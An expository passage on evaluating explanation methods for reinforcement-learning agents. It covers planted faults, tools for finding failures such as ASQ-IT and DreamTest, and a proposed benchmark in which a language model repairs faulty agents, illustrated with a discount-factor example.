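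Even if the correction changes the agent's choice, the new choice may be no better, because the tree can contain other errors that had cancelled out the first one. Suppose the delivery robot overestimates both LONG and LIFT by 3, so that their estimates are 10 and 8, and correctly estimates SHORT at 6. It takes LONG, which is the best route. If a developer corrects only LONG, its estimate falls to 7, below LIFT's 8, and the robot takes LIFT, which is the worst route. Developers therefore need to test the repaired agent in new games as well as check that the fault has gone.

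### Known faults and unknown ones

Researchers often test explanations on agents with planted faults, because they then know the right answer. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent playing Space Invaders could not see its own ship's position. The share of non-experts who identified the fault rose from 57% to 90% after they saw images of slightly altered situations in which the agent would have acted differently.

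A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one because it is large, has a single cause and is certain to exist. Dodge and colleagues, who altered their agents by adding noise to a network, acknowledge that these agents may resemble agents with random errors, while agents in practice tend to make systematic ones. For example, an agent that has rarely seen a damaged base may play well until a base is damaged and then make the same mistake repeatedly.

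Studies of fault-finding could also include some trees with no known faults. Khanna and colleagues' participants knew that the agent would lose and that they should look for problems. In practice, people don't know whether there are any problems to find. If they reported nearly as many problems in a sound tree as in a faulty one, their reports would be of little use to a developer.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people search for video clips of an agent by choosing from menus to describe a situation. In the game Frogger, where a frog has to cross a road and a river, the agent sometimes moved backwards for no apparent reason. A user could ask for clips in which it did this when the road ahead was clear. In a test with people who had some knowledge of AI, those who used the system were better at identifying faulty behaviour than those who saw a fixed set of clips. They also used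 it to test their own theories about the agent and rejected some of them. The clips show only what the agent did, so a chart or tree would still be useful for investigating why.

Programs can search for unknown failures on a larger scale. *DreamTest* (2026) learns from an agent's training records to predict which starting conditions will make it fail, and then searches for more of them. Such a search can seem more successful than it is, because a failure recorded early in training may no longer happen once the agent has improved, and a search that starts from known failures may just find the same ones again. *DreamTest* therefore runs the final agent under the conditions it finds and counts only new failures. On average, its best versions found more new failures than the alternatives in all three test environments. Studies in which people look for faults could likewise count only those that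 still occur in the current agent and that its developers didn't already know about.

### Does the explanation help anyone repair the agent?

Rachum and colleagues propose to judge an explanation by whether it helps someone repair a faulty agent. They have designed a benchmark called EvalXRL but haven't yet published results. In each test, a language model that writes code receives a faulty agent and one explanation method. The model can use the method repeatedly, run experiments and retrain the agent. The method's score depends on how well the repaired agent performs, so naming the fault without fixing it doesn't raise the score.

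The benchmark includes two comparisons that would have helped in several of the earlier studies. In one, the model repairs the agent without any explanation method. In the other, it receives a written description of the fault, which should show how much a nearly perfect explanation could help. The first comparison may be hard to beat, because Rachum and colleagues cite an earlier test of explanations for language models in which no method helped more than having no explanation.

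One planned fault illustrates what charts could contribute. An agent collects treasures worth 10 or 1 in a small grid, but trains with a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. A large treasure two steps away is worth 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 to the agent, so it prefers a small one worth 1 that it can collect immediately. Another planned fault keeps the discount factor at 0.99 but lowers the large treasure's reward to 1.5.

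Reward bars would show a surprisingly low value for the large treasure in both cases. An undiscounted timeline of expected rewards could distinguish the cases, because the treasure would appear as 10 in the first and 1.5 in the second. But a model that can read the training code might notice either number without a chart. The chart would then get no credit on the benchmark, even if it showed the fault clearly.
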